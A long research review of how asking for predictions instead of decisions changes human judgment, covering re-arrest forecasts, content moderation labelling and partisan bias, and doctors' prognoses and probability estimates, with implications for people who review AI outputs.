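When there are several possible outcomes, people may not predict the one they consider most likely. Sun and LeBoeuf (2025), in *Prediction That Conflicts With Judgment*, found that this happens more often when even the most likely outcome has a low chance, such as 20%. The result then feels hard to foresee, so people follow a gut feeling or choose at random. A reviewer asked which of five things will go wrong with an AI's plan might do the same. Asking for a separate probability for each would preserve the reviewer's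 ranking.

### How people used the algorithm

Participants who answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate then moved their probabilities an average of 37% of the way towards it. Their yes-or-no answers changed less, matching the algorithm's verdict (its estimate converted to a yes or no at 50%) in 61.7% of cases before they saw the estimate and 65.4% afterwards. The chance that they gave a randomly chosen rearrested offender a higher probability than one who wasn't rearrested rose from 60.1% to 62.9%. The accuracy of their yes-or-no answers rose only from 56.7% to 57.6%, which was not statistically significant. Participants thus became slightly better at telling the two groups apart, but this was hard to see in their yes-or-no answers. However, the screen showed the algorithm's percentage without a verdict, and people might have changed more of their yes-or-no answers if it had shown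 one.

People were also much more willing to switch to "yes" than to "no". They switched about half the time when they had answered "no" and the algorithm predicted re-arrest, but only 15% of the time when they had answered "yes" and it predicted no re-arrest. This fits the idea that they disliked missing a re-arrest more than raising a false alarm.

People who answered before seeing the algorithm's estimate were right about as often as those who saw it straight away (57.6% and 57.4% of the time). Green and Chen had found a small benefit from answering first. Those who answered first also ended up closer to the algorithm's estimate, at 13.3 percentage points away on average instead of 16.1. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already shown their own judgment felt freer to accept the algorithm's, while the others may have wanted to prove that they weren't just copying it.

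These people spent a median of 10 seconds per case, and correct answers took no longer on average than wrong ones. They were the more attentive recruits, since about 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey failed an attention check and had to stop. Their judgments are more like those of someone clicking through an agent's permission prompts than those of a reviewer who studies each case.

While participants were being told the outcomes, those who thought they were more accurate generally were. After the feedback stopped, their estimates of their own accuracy had no relation to their actual accuracy, and on average they thought they were right 66% of the time when the actual figure was 57.5%. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking predictions against outcomes.

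### Predictions and prison sentences

The Pennsylvania records also contain the judges' sentences. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges jailed 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, which are less serious. The two groups were re-arrested at almost the same rate, 47% and 45%, so the sentences look badly wrong if they are scored as forecasts of re-arrest.

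But the judges had to do more than forecast re-arrest. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines call for punishment in proportion to the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record, and judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the recommended range. Across all offences, each one-level rise in the state's score for the gravity of the crime was associated with 63% higher odds of jail, after allowing for the offender's record, but only 5% higher odds that a participant would predict re-arrest.

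Prison could have lowered the felony group's re-arrest rate and so hidden a higher risk. Fogliato and colleagues think this unlikely, given other research on imprisonment, and argue that it couldn't explain such a wide gap anyway. The study's participants predicted re-arrest for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanour group, so a court that jailed people based on those predictions would imprison the two groups at similar rates. It would no longer be punishing people in proportion to their crimes, which would be a change of policy rather than a reduction in judges' errors.

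## Content moderation: asking what is there, what breaks the rule, or what others would say

Content moderators decide whether posts, comments and images may stay on a platform, often after software has flagged them. A court can check a prediction of re-arrest against later records, but no later event shows whether a comment was obscene. Researchers have tried two alternatives to asking people for a verdict. They ask people what a post contains and apply a fixed rule to decide whether it is a violation, or they ask people to predict how others would judge it. Most participants are online raters paid small sums to label posts, often to train moderation software, and evidence from working moderators is much rarer.

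### Facts and verdicts

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four rules: an office dress code, a school-meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features. The pet code, for example, excluded any dog that was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. They collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each rule and recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each item, 20 people answered a factual question and 20 others answered a question about the rule.

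People in the factual group never saw the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. People in the rule group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers recruited the groups in successive batches instead of randomising individuals, but the difference between the groups remained after controlling for demographics.

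People reported more violations under all four rules when asked the factual question. According to *Study*, Zewe's MIT news article on the research, the gap was 8 percentage points for the dress code and 20 for the dogs. It was about as large for meals as for dogs, and about as small for forum comments as for the dress code.

Suppose 20 people in each group see a photograph of a stocky, slightly scruffy dog. In the factual group, 12 people call it large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. In the rule group, whose members know that a "yes" would keep the dog out of the building, only 8 say it breaks the code. A majority vote would exclude the dog in the first group and admit it in the second. Under the bell-curve model, this difference would arise if both groups formed the same impressions but the rule group required half a standard deviation more evidence.

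Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the dog the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation could hurt someone, while misdescribing a photograph would not. The way the researchers combined the factual answers may also contribute, because they counted a single reported feature as a violation. Someone who mistakenly sees each of the three features 10% of the time will see at least one of them 27% of the time. A person who judges the dog as a whole may not accumulate errors like this. The factual group did report 11 of the 12 features more often than the rule group, but people in the rule group marked features to justify a verdict, so they had little reason to mark any on a dog they had admitted.

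To test whether the rule group answered differently because it knew more about the setting, the researchers told a third group what the factual answers were for, such as finding dogs that "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". The gap between factual answers and verdicts remained, and the extra context made no significant difference for meals and dogs.

The gap was generally larger for disputed items, which the researchers defined as those where at least 20% of the factual group disagreed with the rest. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 38% of all meals and 63% of disputed meals. They did so for only 3.5% of forum comments, no more than chance would produce in 2,000 separate tests. The average gap for comments was still statistically clear, but the evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to real moderation.

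In a smaller check, people who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they marked the features before or after deciding. Asking reviewers of AI to describe an output before they approve it might therefore change little. The same could be true of asking them for a prediction if they know the cutoff for rejection. If a 10% risk triggers rejection, they can write 9% for an output they want to let through. The factual group couldn't do this, because they didn't know how their answers would be used.

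Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them on new items against the rule group's verdicts. Classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and wrongly flagged more items as violations. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from adding random errors to 20–40% of the training labels. On forum comments, the classifiers trained on factual labels predicted more violations by similar margins for comments mentioning men (13.5 points) and women (14.6 points).

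### Which group is wrong?

These tests count the rule group's verdicts as correct, so they can't show that the factual group described the dogs badly. The pet code didn't define "large". If it had said over 25 kilograms, someone could have weighed the dogs and counted each group's errors. Without a definition, which group is wrong depends on what the building's owner wants. An owner who wants the wording applied to every dog alike has reason to worry that the rule group was lenient, but if the aim is a judgment that residents would stand by when a neighbour's pet is at stake, the factual group was too harsh. Balagopalan and colleagues favour the second aim for software that imitates human judgment, but they say it is an open question whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict.

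A factual question, like a prediction question with a fixed rule, means the reviewer no longer decides the verdict, although it isn't a forecast. The experiment shows that this can change how many items fail, even when the rule and the items stay the same. A company that stopped asking for approvals and kept its old standard might reject far more outputs. It could bring the total back down by requiring more reviewers to report a problem before it blocks an output, but it might still block different outputs than before.

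Balagopalan and colleagues also describe a 1970 study by Simon and Mahan that comes closer to a prediction question. Jurors who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime were less likely to convict. Green and Chen had expected a question about risk to have the opposite effect and make judges and lenders stricter. Both could be right if a question makes people worry more about one kind of error. Estimating the chance of guilt may remind jurors of their doubts, while estimating the chance of harm may remind reviewers of what could go wrong.

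### Partisan bias in facts and in verdicts

Raters' views and age affect how they label posts. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) found that the political leanings and sexist attitudes of 109 online raters affected both how accurately they labelled misogynistic tweets and how readily they called something hate speech. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024), teenagers and young adults generally found less hate than other raters, and middle-aged and older people found more.

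A factual question could reduce such bias if people agree more about facts than about what to do. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans two false headlines, one flattering to each party. Participants read that fact-checkers had found both headlines false. They said whether the platform should remove each headline and how accurate they thought it was.

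| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican headlines: should be removed | 75% | 34% | 41 points |
| Pro-Republican headlines: rated accurate | 11% | 32% | 21 points |
| Pro-Democratic headlines: should be removed | 64% | 34% | 30 points |
| Pro-Democratic headlines: rated accurate | 25% | 21% | 4 points |

The parties disagreed much less about whether headlines were accurate than about whether to remove them. This may be partly because participants had just read the right answer. Even so, supporters of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their own side, so asking a factual question doesn't remove partisan bias.

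Most of the disagreement about removal wasn't about facts. Among people who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also reports partisan differences over removal among people with accurate beliefs. If a platform asked reviewers only whether headlines were false and removed those they judged false, most of the partisan gap in individual decisions would disappear. But the platform would have closed the gap by adopting a rule closer to what Democrats want, not by correcting Republicans' mistakes.

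Democrats also showed some favouritism. They were 11 percentage points less likely to remove false headlines that helped their own party. Appel and colleagues estimate that about 62% of this gap arose because Democrats were more willing to believe those headlines. Asking reviewers whether a headline is true would leave that part in place.

### Predicting what other people would say

The other approach is to ask raters how other people would judge a post. *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) reports two experiments in which 1,590 Democrats and Republicans said whether statements were arguments, then what they believed others would say. The parties consistently differed less in their beliefs about others than in their own judgments.

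*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that helps explain when predicting others' ratings makes answers more accurate. In the model, a rating is the sum of the truth, an error common to the rater's group, and the rater's individual noise. Suppose an article deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale of how misleading it is, but Democrats rate it 5 and Republicans rate it 3. If everyone knows roughly how the other side sees the article and predicts the average rating, both groups give the correct answer, 4.

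Now suppose that hardly anyone has seen the document that proves the article misleading, so both groups also rate it two points too low. Their own ratings are 3 and 1, and both groups predict an average of 2. The groups' predictions agree, as before, but 2 is two points below the correct rating. Predicting what most people would say removes the errors that make a rater unusual, but not the errors that everyone shares. The same problem arises whenever predictions are scored against other people's answers, as in some forecasting tournaments.

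*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) found a case in which raters agreed with each other but were wrong. It recruited 753 American raters, divided fairly evenly among Democrats, Republicans and Independents, to judge YouTube comments on news videos. Raters said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political identities. Democrats and Independents agreed closely about what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted Republicans' actual answers well. A platform that measured only the agreement between these raters would have judged them reliable. Republicans were even worse at predicting what the other groups would find offensive.

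People also make systematic mistakes about what their political opponents would remove. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked whether they would remove each post and whether a typical Democrat or Republican would. Democrats wanted more posts removed overall, usually by 10 to 20 points, but both parties were more willing to remove posts attacking Black or Jewish people than posts attacking white people. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people and overestimated how often they would remove attacks on white people. Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people and on Jewish people. A moderator who guessed what the other party would remove, instead of giving their own opinion, would therefore introduce a different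 bias.

A majority can also be wrong because it lacks knowledge that a minority has. Suppose one rater in ten recognises a phrase in a post as a slur against their community. That rater would call the post hateful if asked for their own view, but if asked what most people would say, they would correctly predict "not hateful", and the information that the phrase is a slur would be lost. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) proposes software that predicts how members of the targeted group would rate a post. If they would disagree with the majority, the post can go to a human moderator. Raters could make this prediction instead, but the YouTube experiment suggests that raters outside the group may be bad at it.

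Duan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, compared people's predictions of others' opinions with real ratings. They first had 546 people rate the toxicity of 120 online comments aimed at men or women, with about 54 women and 54 men rating each comment. Another 258 people then estimated what percentage of women, of men, or of both would call each comment toxic. When both kinds of answer cost the same, estimating a group's opinion was often less accurate than asking its members directly. The estimates varied less from person to person but were more biased.

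An invented example shows how the number of raters affects which method is more accurate. Suppose 60% of women consider a comment toxic. If five women give their own opinions, the share who say "toxic" will typically miss the true figure by about 22 points. If five other people estimate the share instead, and their estimates centre on 45% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average will typically miss by about 17 points. With 20 people in each group, the direct answers miss by about 11 points and the estimates by about 16, because averaging more answers reduces the scatter but not the 15-point bias in the estimates.

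Duan and colleagues found that predictions helped when money was short and members of the group were expensive to reach. Predictions improved when people estimated men's and women's opinions together. The best results on a limited budget came from many cheap predictions by outsiders, corrected with a few direct answers from the group. Reviewers' predictions about AI outputs might need correcting in the same way, with an organisation checking a small sample thoroughly to estimate how biased the rest are.

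### Looking for evidence before judging

Resnick and colleagues asked three groups of raters on Mechanical Turk how misleading 368 online articles were, and varied what each group did before answering. One group only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link, and a third reviewed links that the second group had found. Each article received 54 ratings per group, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists also rated the articles.

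| | Read only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for political articles in one of the two collections | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

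The last two rows show how many raters it took to predict another journalist's ratings as well as one or three journalists could. When raters searched for evidence, the correlation between ratings across party lines rose about a third of the way from its read-only level to perfect agreement. When they reviewed others' links, it rose almost half of the way. In the second collection of articles, however, agreement across party lines hardly changed.

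People who reviewed others' links had the highest partisan agreement, but large panels of them matched the journalists less well than panels of people who had searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links gave raters the same errors, which averaging can't remove. An organisation that chose its review method by reviewer agreement would have chosen the less accurate one.

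The advantage of searching may be somewhat exaggerated. More people dropped out or failed the instructions quiz when they had to search, so those who remained may have been more conscientious. The journalists had also searched for evidence, which could have brought their ratings closer to those of raters who searched. Liberals' ratings matched the journalists' better than conservatives' did, but the experiment can't show whether liberals were more accurate or the journalists shared their bias.

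Searching takes longer, and the researchers offered raters $1 per article to do it instead of 50 cents. But it also reduced the number of raters needed, so the researchers estimate that matching one journalist would have cost $4 with either kind of research and $5.50 without. A prediction question might bring some of the same benefit if it prompts reviewers of AI to look for evidence, but an organisation could also keep the approval question and require the search directly.

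### Working moderators

Professional moderators judge posts differently from online raters. Resnick and colleagues note that platforms make them apply detailed guidelines about particular kinds of claims, such as a Twitter policy against misrepresenting how well vaccines protect people. A moderator checking for such a claim is answering something close to a factual question. Professionals' factual answers and verdicts could therefore differ less than those of the people who judged dogs and school meals. Balagopalan's team told Zewe they wanted to repeat their experiment with experts such as doctors or lawyers.

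The best evidence on changing the question for professionals comes from Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, a particular risk for those who read false claims all day. The researchers worked with TaskUs, a company that moderates content for large technology firms. In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 Covid-19 headlines. After an unrelated task, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition made moderators more likely to believe a headline without clearly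 making them worse at telling true from false.

In the second experiment, some of the 239 moderators again started by rating how interesting the headlines were, while others started by rating their accuracy. Those who rated interest first later found repeated false headlines more believable than new ones. Rating accuracy first eliminated this effect, although the 95% interval for the difference between the groups only just excluded zero. Larger experiments with the general public in India and the Philippines produced the same result with much less uncertainty.

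This supports the idea that a question can direct attention, but the study compared rating accuracy with rating interest. A moderator who has to allow or remove a post is probably already thinking harder about it than someone rating how interesting it is. The researchers also measured later belief rather than removal decisions, and people who had already rated a headline as false might have remembered their answer and repeated it.

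A general reminder to be careful may not be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports that warning people that some statements might be false, either before they first saw the statements or before they rated them, did not significantly reduce their tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. Labels and other cues about whether a particular statement was true did change this tendency. If a question about accuracy helps moderators, it may be because they have to answer it for each claim.

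## Doctors asked how likely rather than what to do

A biopsy, a scan or a death often shows whether a doctor was right, whereas later events rarely show whether a post deserved removal. Doctors have also been asked for years to make a prediction in place of a decision about care.

### The surprise question

Palliative care relieves the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients plan for the end of their lives, often alongside treatment. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) often raise the subject only when a patient is very close to death, according to White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021), in *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*. The surprise question is meant to prompt them sooner. Doctors make a yes-or-no prediction, asking themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next 12 months, instead of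 deciding directly who needs palliative care. If the answer is no, they consider palliative care or a conversation about the patient's wishes.

*The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis* (Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) explains the question's odd wording. Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live, so the question has them consider whether death is possible rather than likely.

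Two large meta-analyses measured how well the answers predict death. *The utility of the surprise question* (van Lummel, Ietswaard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 59 studies with 88,268 assessments. Doctors and nurses had flagged 71.4% of the patients who died (sensitivity) and left 74.0% of the survivors unflagged (specificity). Gupta and colleagues pooled 56 groups of patients, many from the same studies, and found 69% for both measures. Under the bell-curve model, these figures correspond to a discrimination of about 1.0 to 1.2. Members of the public scored only 0.4 to 0.5 when judging AI advice or predicting re-arrest, but the doctors knew their patients, and some of the cases were probably easy.

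The share of flagged patients who die also depends on the base rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will die within a year. At van Lummel's rates, doctors would flag about 283 patients, of whom 36 would die, and miss the other 14 deaths. If 250 of the 1,000 were going to die, nearly half of the flagged patients would die. In the first case, doctors would flag 247 patients who survive, but an early conversation about care may do them little harm and some good.

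These studies score predictions of survival, but the doctor's decision is about what care the patient needs. A patient with years to live may need help with pain now, while another may die suddenly without ever having needed palliative care. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* points out that the question was designed to prompt doctors to think about a patient's care, not to forecast survival. The answer can also affect the outcome if it leads a doctor to limit treatment, and van Lummel and colleagues marked down studies where this could have happened.

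*Adding a second surprise question triggers general practitioners to increase the thoroughness* (Weijers, Veldhoven and colleagues, 2018) reports a small randomised trial of whether asking doctors the surprise question changes the care they plan. It is one of the few experiments that randomly assigned professionals to answer a prediction question or not and then looked at their plans. 28 Dutch GPs read four patient descriptions and wrote down what care they would arrange. One group got no extra question, a second got the surprise question, and a third also had to say whether they would be surprised if the patient were still alive after a year. The researchers scored each plan out of 21 for the elements of palliative care it covered.

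The average scores were 4.5 with no question, 4.6 with one and 3.6 with two. With nine or ten GPs in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect, but there is no sign of a benefit. The paper's title is based on a comparison within the group asked two questions, where GPs wrote fuller plans for patients they expected to die within the year, as they probably would have done without the second question.

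### Surprise and probability

White and colleagues asked 250 GPs in six European countries about 20 invented patients. For each patient, the GPs said whether they would be surprised if the patient died (the "surprise question"), then estimated the probability of death within a year. The researchers looked for each GP's threshold, the probability above which that GP always answered "no, I would not be surprised".

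The average threshold was 49.8%, but it ranged from 40.6% among Dutch GPs to 57.0% among Italian ones, and individuals varied far more than countries did. Only 45% of the GPs were fully consistent, with a single cut-off separating all their "yes" answers from their "no" answers. The rest gave both answers over some range of probabilities. Members of the public predicting re-arrest were inconsistent in the same way, so medical training doesn't seem to prevent it.

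White's method probably puts the threshold too high, because a single stray "yes" at a high probability raises it. The GPs' answers typically fluctuated between about 33% and 50%. By the cost rule, a cut-off in that range makes sense if failing to flag a dying patient is one to two times as bad as flagging someone who survives. That ratio seems low for a screening question, since the main downside of flagging someone is a conversation. Despite the wording, many GPs seem to have answered whether death was likely.

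*How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice* (Kupf, Thanner and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of answer with actual deaths. Eighteen cancer doctors at a German hospital predicted whether patients they were discharging would be alive in six months. The study had three one-month phases. In the first, doctors answered the surprise question ("Would you be surprised?"). In the second, after training, they instead said whether survival was more likely than not. In the third, after repeat training, they also gave a probability in steps of 10 points.

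In that last phase, the doctors' yes-or-no answers were right 84.3% of the time. Their probabilities were right 83.1% of the time, counting anything above about 50% as a yes. So asking for a probability made practically no difference to their accuracy. However, the same doctors gave both answers about the same patients, which would tend to keep the two figures close.

The probabilities did show which judgments to distrust. When doctors answered 30% or less, or 70% or more, they were right 89.9% of the time. When they answered between 40% and 60%, they were right 54.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. These figures imply that about one answer in five fell in the middle range. A hospital could send those cases to a second doctor. Some research on prognosis counts every answer from 40% to 60% as an error, which would hide this benefit and make the probabilities look worse.

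Kupf and colleagues also report that about half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival survived, and that predictions at other levels matched outcomes similarly well. This is hard to reconcile with their Brier score of 0.193, because well-calibrated probabilities that fall on the right side of 50% in 83% of cases should score below 0.17.

Training may have mattered more than the form of the question. The yes-or-no answers were right 72.6% of the time in the first phase, 74.0% in the second and 84.3% in the third. The question was reworded at the same time as the first round of training, when accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. Doctors in their first year of oncology improved from 60.7% to 81.1%. They had received a brochure with survival figures for the 21 most common cancers in the clinic, and a lecture on starting from those figures and then adjusting for the individual patient. However,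 each phase involved different patients and there was no untrained group for comparison, so part of the gain could be because outcomes were easier to predict for the patients in the third phase.

The doctors were much worse at estimating how long patients would live. Only 25.9% of these estimates came within a third of the actual survival time, and training did not reliably improve them. A prediction question can therefore fail simply because nobody can know enough to answer it accurately.

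### How well doctors estimate probabilities

Cancer specialists see many of their patients die, so they have some chance to learn how often it happens. Doctors who look for rare diseases in mostly healthy people are far worse at estimating probabilities. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, nearly all of them doctors and about half still in training. They read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published research.

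| Disease | Before the test: median estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

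Every median is above the range that the evidence supports. Some of the gap for urinary infections may be due to different definitions of infection. The patient had bacteria in his urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. The panel did not count this as an infection, but some doctors might.

Bayes' rule helps locate the mistakes. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The odds after a test result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that result occurs in people with the disease as in people without it.

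The breast cancer question described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors. Her risk before the test is about 0.3%, or odds of 0.003. Research estimates of the likelihood ratio for a positive mammogram range from 13 to 33. A ratio of 20 raises her odds to 0.06, a probability of about 6%. The practitioners' median estimate of her risk before the test was 5%, or odds of 0.053. From there, the same mammogram raises the odds to 1.05, a probability of 51%, which is close to their median answer of 50%. The typical doctor's error therefore came mainly from assuming a risk before the test of 5% rather than 0.3%.

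Doctors also misjudged other test results. A negative mammogram should have cut their estimated odds of breast cancer to between a quarter and a twentieth of the earlier value, but the median estimate stayed at 5%. A positive exercise stress test is weak evidence of heart disease, with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 2.7, but doctors treated it as if the ratio were about 21. They should have raised their initial estimate of 10% to roughly 20%, but they raised it to 70%.

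Doctors overestimated the risk even when they were given the base rate. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would identify the 1 who is ill and wrongly flag about 50 others, so a positive result means about a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95%. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul gave the same answer to a similar question and overestimated the risk in all six clinical cases they considered.

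Reviewers of AI outputs could make the same mistake if they think mainly about how often bad outputs look suspicious, and not about how many good ones do. The German training programme, which started doctors with survival figures for similar patients, is a more promising way to supply a base rate than stating it and relying on people to do the arithmetic.

### From estimates to actions

Morgan and colleagues also asked practitioners what they would do. After a positive chest X-ray for pneumonia, 99.6% would prescribe antibiotics, and 72.5% would even after a negative one. The true risk of pneumonia after a negative X-ray is still 10% to 19%, so prescribing is the right choice if missing pneumonia is more than about four to nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics.

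Suppose a clinic had asked practitioners only to estimate each patient's risk, and had treated anyone whose estimate was 30% or more. About three-quarters of practitioners gave estimates that high after a negative X-ray, so this rule would have led to about as many prescriptions as the practitioners' own decisions did. It would have led to none if the clinic had used the risk that the evidence supports.

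Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, recorded both doctors' risk estimates and their inclination to refer for the same cases, which helps show whether better estimates lead doctors to act better. They showed 157 British GPs 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient. They then saw an algorithm's risk score and could change both answers.

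After seeing the score, the GPs changed how inclined they were to refer 26% of the time, but reversed their decision on whether to refer only 3% of the time (about 90 of roughly 3,100 decisions). The changes brought decisions closer to the British guideline, which recommends an urgent referral when the risk of cancer is above 3%. By the cost rule, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

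A better estimate often leaves the right decision unchanged. A GP who lowers an estimate from 20% to 5% has become much more accurate but should still refer the patient. According to *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, the GPs in the study were more likely to change a decision if they had underestimated the risk than if they had overestimated it, and were reluctant to withhold a referral when the algorithm gave a low score. The online participants in the Pennsylvania re-arrest study were also reluctant to switch to the less cautious answer.

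Better estimates therefore led to referral decisions slightly closer to the guideline. The patients were fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the changes would have found more cancers. It also can't show whether stating a risk affected the decision, because every GP estimated the risk before considering a referral.

A threshold as low as 3% would be hard to apply to doctors' own estimates. *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* describes 48 similar cases built with a cancer risk calculator. The median risk was 4.65% in the cases that called for an urgent referral and 1.30% in the others. GPs would have to tell these risks apart, but Morgan's practitioners put the risk of breast cancer at 5% for a woman whose risk was about 0.3%. If GPs overestimated bowel cancer risk as badly, a rule based on their estimates would refer almost everyone.

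*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question in medicine. Professional radiologists assessed patients' X-rays, giving both the probability of an abnormality and a decision about follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have.

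Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The researchers attribute this to two errors the radiologists made when estimating probabilities. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same image.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The radiologist notices the shadow, and the AI reports pneumonia because of the same shadow. The shadow is the only new evidence, so the correct probability is 50%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as independent evidence would multiply the odds by four again and reach 80%.

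These radiologists were already answering a prediction question, and they still gave the AI's advice too little weight. The mistake isn't limited to radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) finds that people in a different experiment also gave AI recommendations too little weight. The people who judged Wikipedia statements made a different mistake, which was to overrate their own findings. A fixed rule applied afterwards can't correct either mistake.

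### Doctors against formulas

If experts' probabilities are often poor, a formula might do better. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting, for example, whether students would do well or prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well in almost every study. In 2000, a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 such comparisons in medicine and psychology found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

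The experts in this research often made explicit predictions, and simple formulas were still at least as accurate. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a person may be swayed by a vivid detail or a recent case. Anyone who wants to predict accurately whether an AI's output will cause harm should therefore consider a statistical model before hiring people to estimate the probability.

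Experts can predict better than a formula when they know something relevant that it leaves out, as Meehl himself acknowledged. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. However, people often override the formula because of details that turn out not to matter. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although one would expect an interview to reveal something that isn't in the file.

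A later review of medical diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015), was more favorable to doctors. It found 31 studies in which doctors and a formula judged the same real patients. The doctors could use anything they noticed in the examination. In 36 of 46 comparisons, the doctors and the formula missed a similar proportion of diagnoses, and in 9 of those the formula also raised fewer false alarms. In 8 others the formula missed more diagnoses, and it raised fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. No formula did better than the doctors on both kinds of error.

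The studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, are especially relevant. In two very large ones, emergency doctors estimated the probability that real patients had a clot, and the researchers applied a fixed rule that counted any estimate below 15% as low risk. The table shows the figures Sanders and colleagues give for these studies, with discrimination calculated from the bell-curve model.

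| Study and method | Clots missed | Patients without a clot flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,940 patients: doctors' estimates | 31% | 30% | 1.0 |
| 7,940 patients: Wells score | 32% | 28% | 1.1 |
| 8,138 patients: doctors' estimates | 29% | 31% | 1.0 |
| 8,138 patients: PERC rule | 4% | 75% | 1.1 |

The Wells score adds up points for a patient's symptoms and history, and it made almost the same errors as the doctors. The PERC rule clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. It missed far fewer clots, but under the bell-curve model this was mainly because it had a much lower threshold, and it was hardly better at telling patients with clots from those without. Compared with the doctors' estimates, it flagged about 24 more patients without clots for each extra clot it caught. It is therefore the better choice if missing a clot is more than 24 times as bad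 as an unnecessary test. A doctor could get much closer to its results by lowering the 15% cut-off.

Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds explain most of the differences they found. Their evidence has weaknesses that could favour either the doctors or the formulas. In many of the studies, the doctors filled in a form listing the facts that the formula used, which may have improved their judgment. In others, researchers calculated the formula's result afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis.

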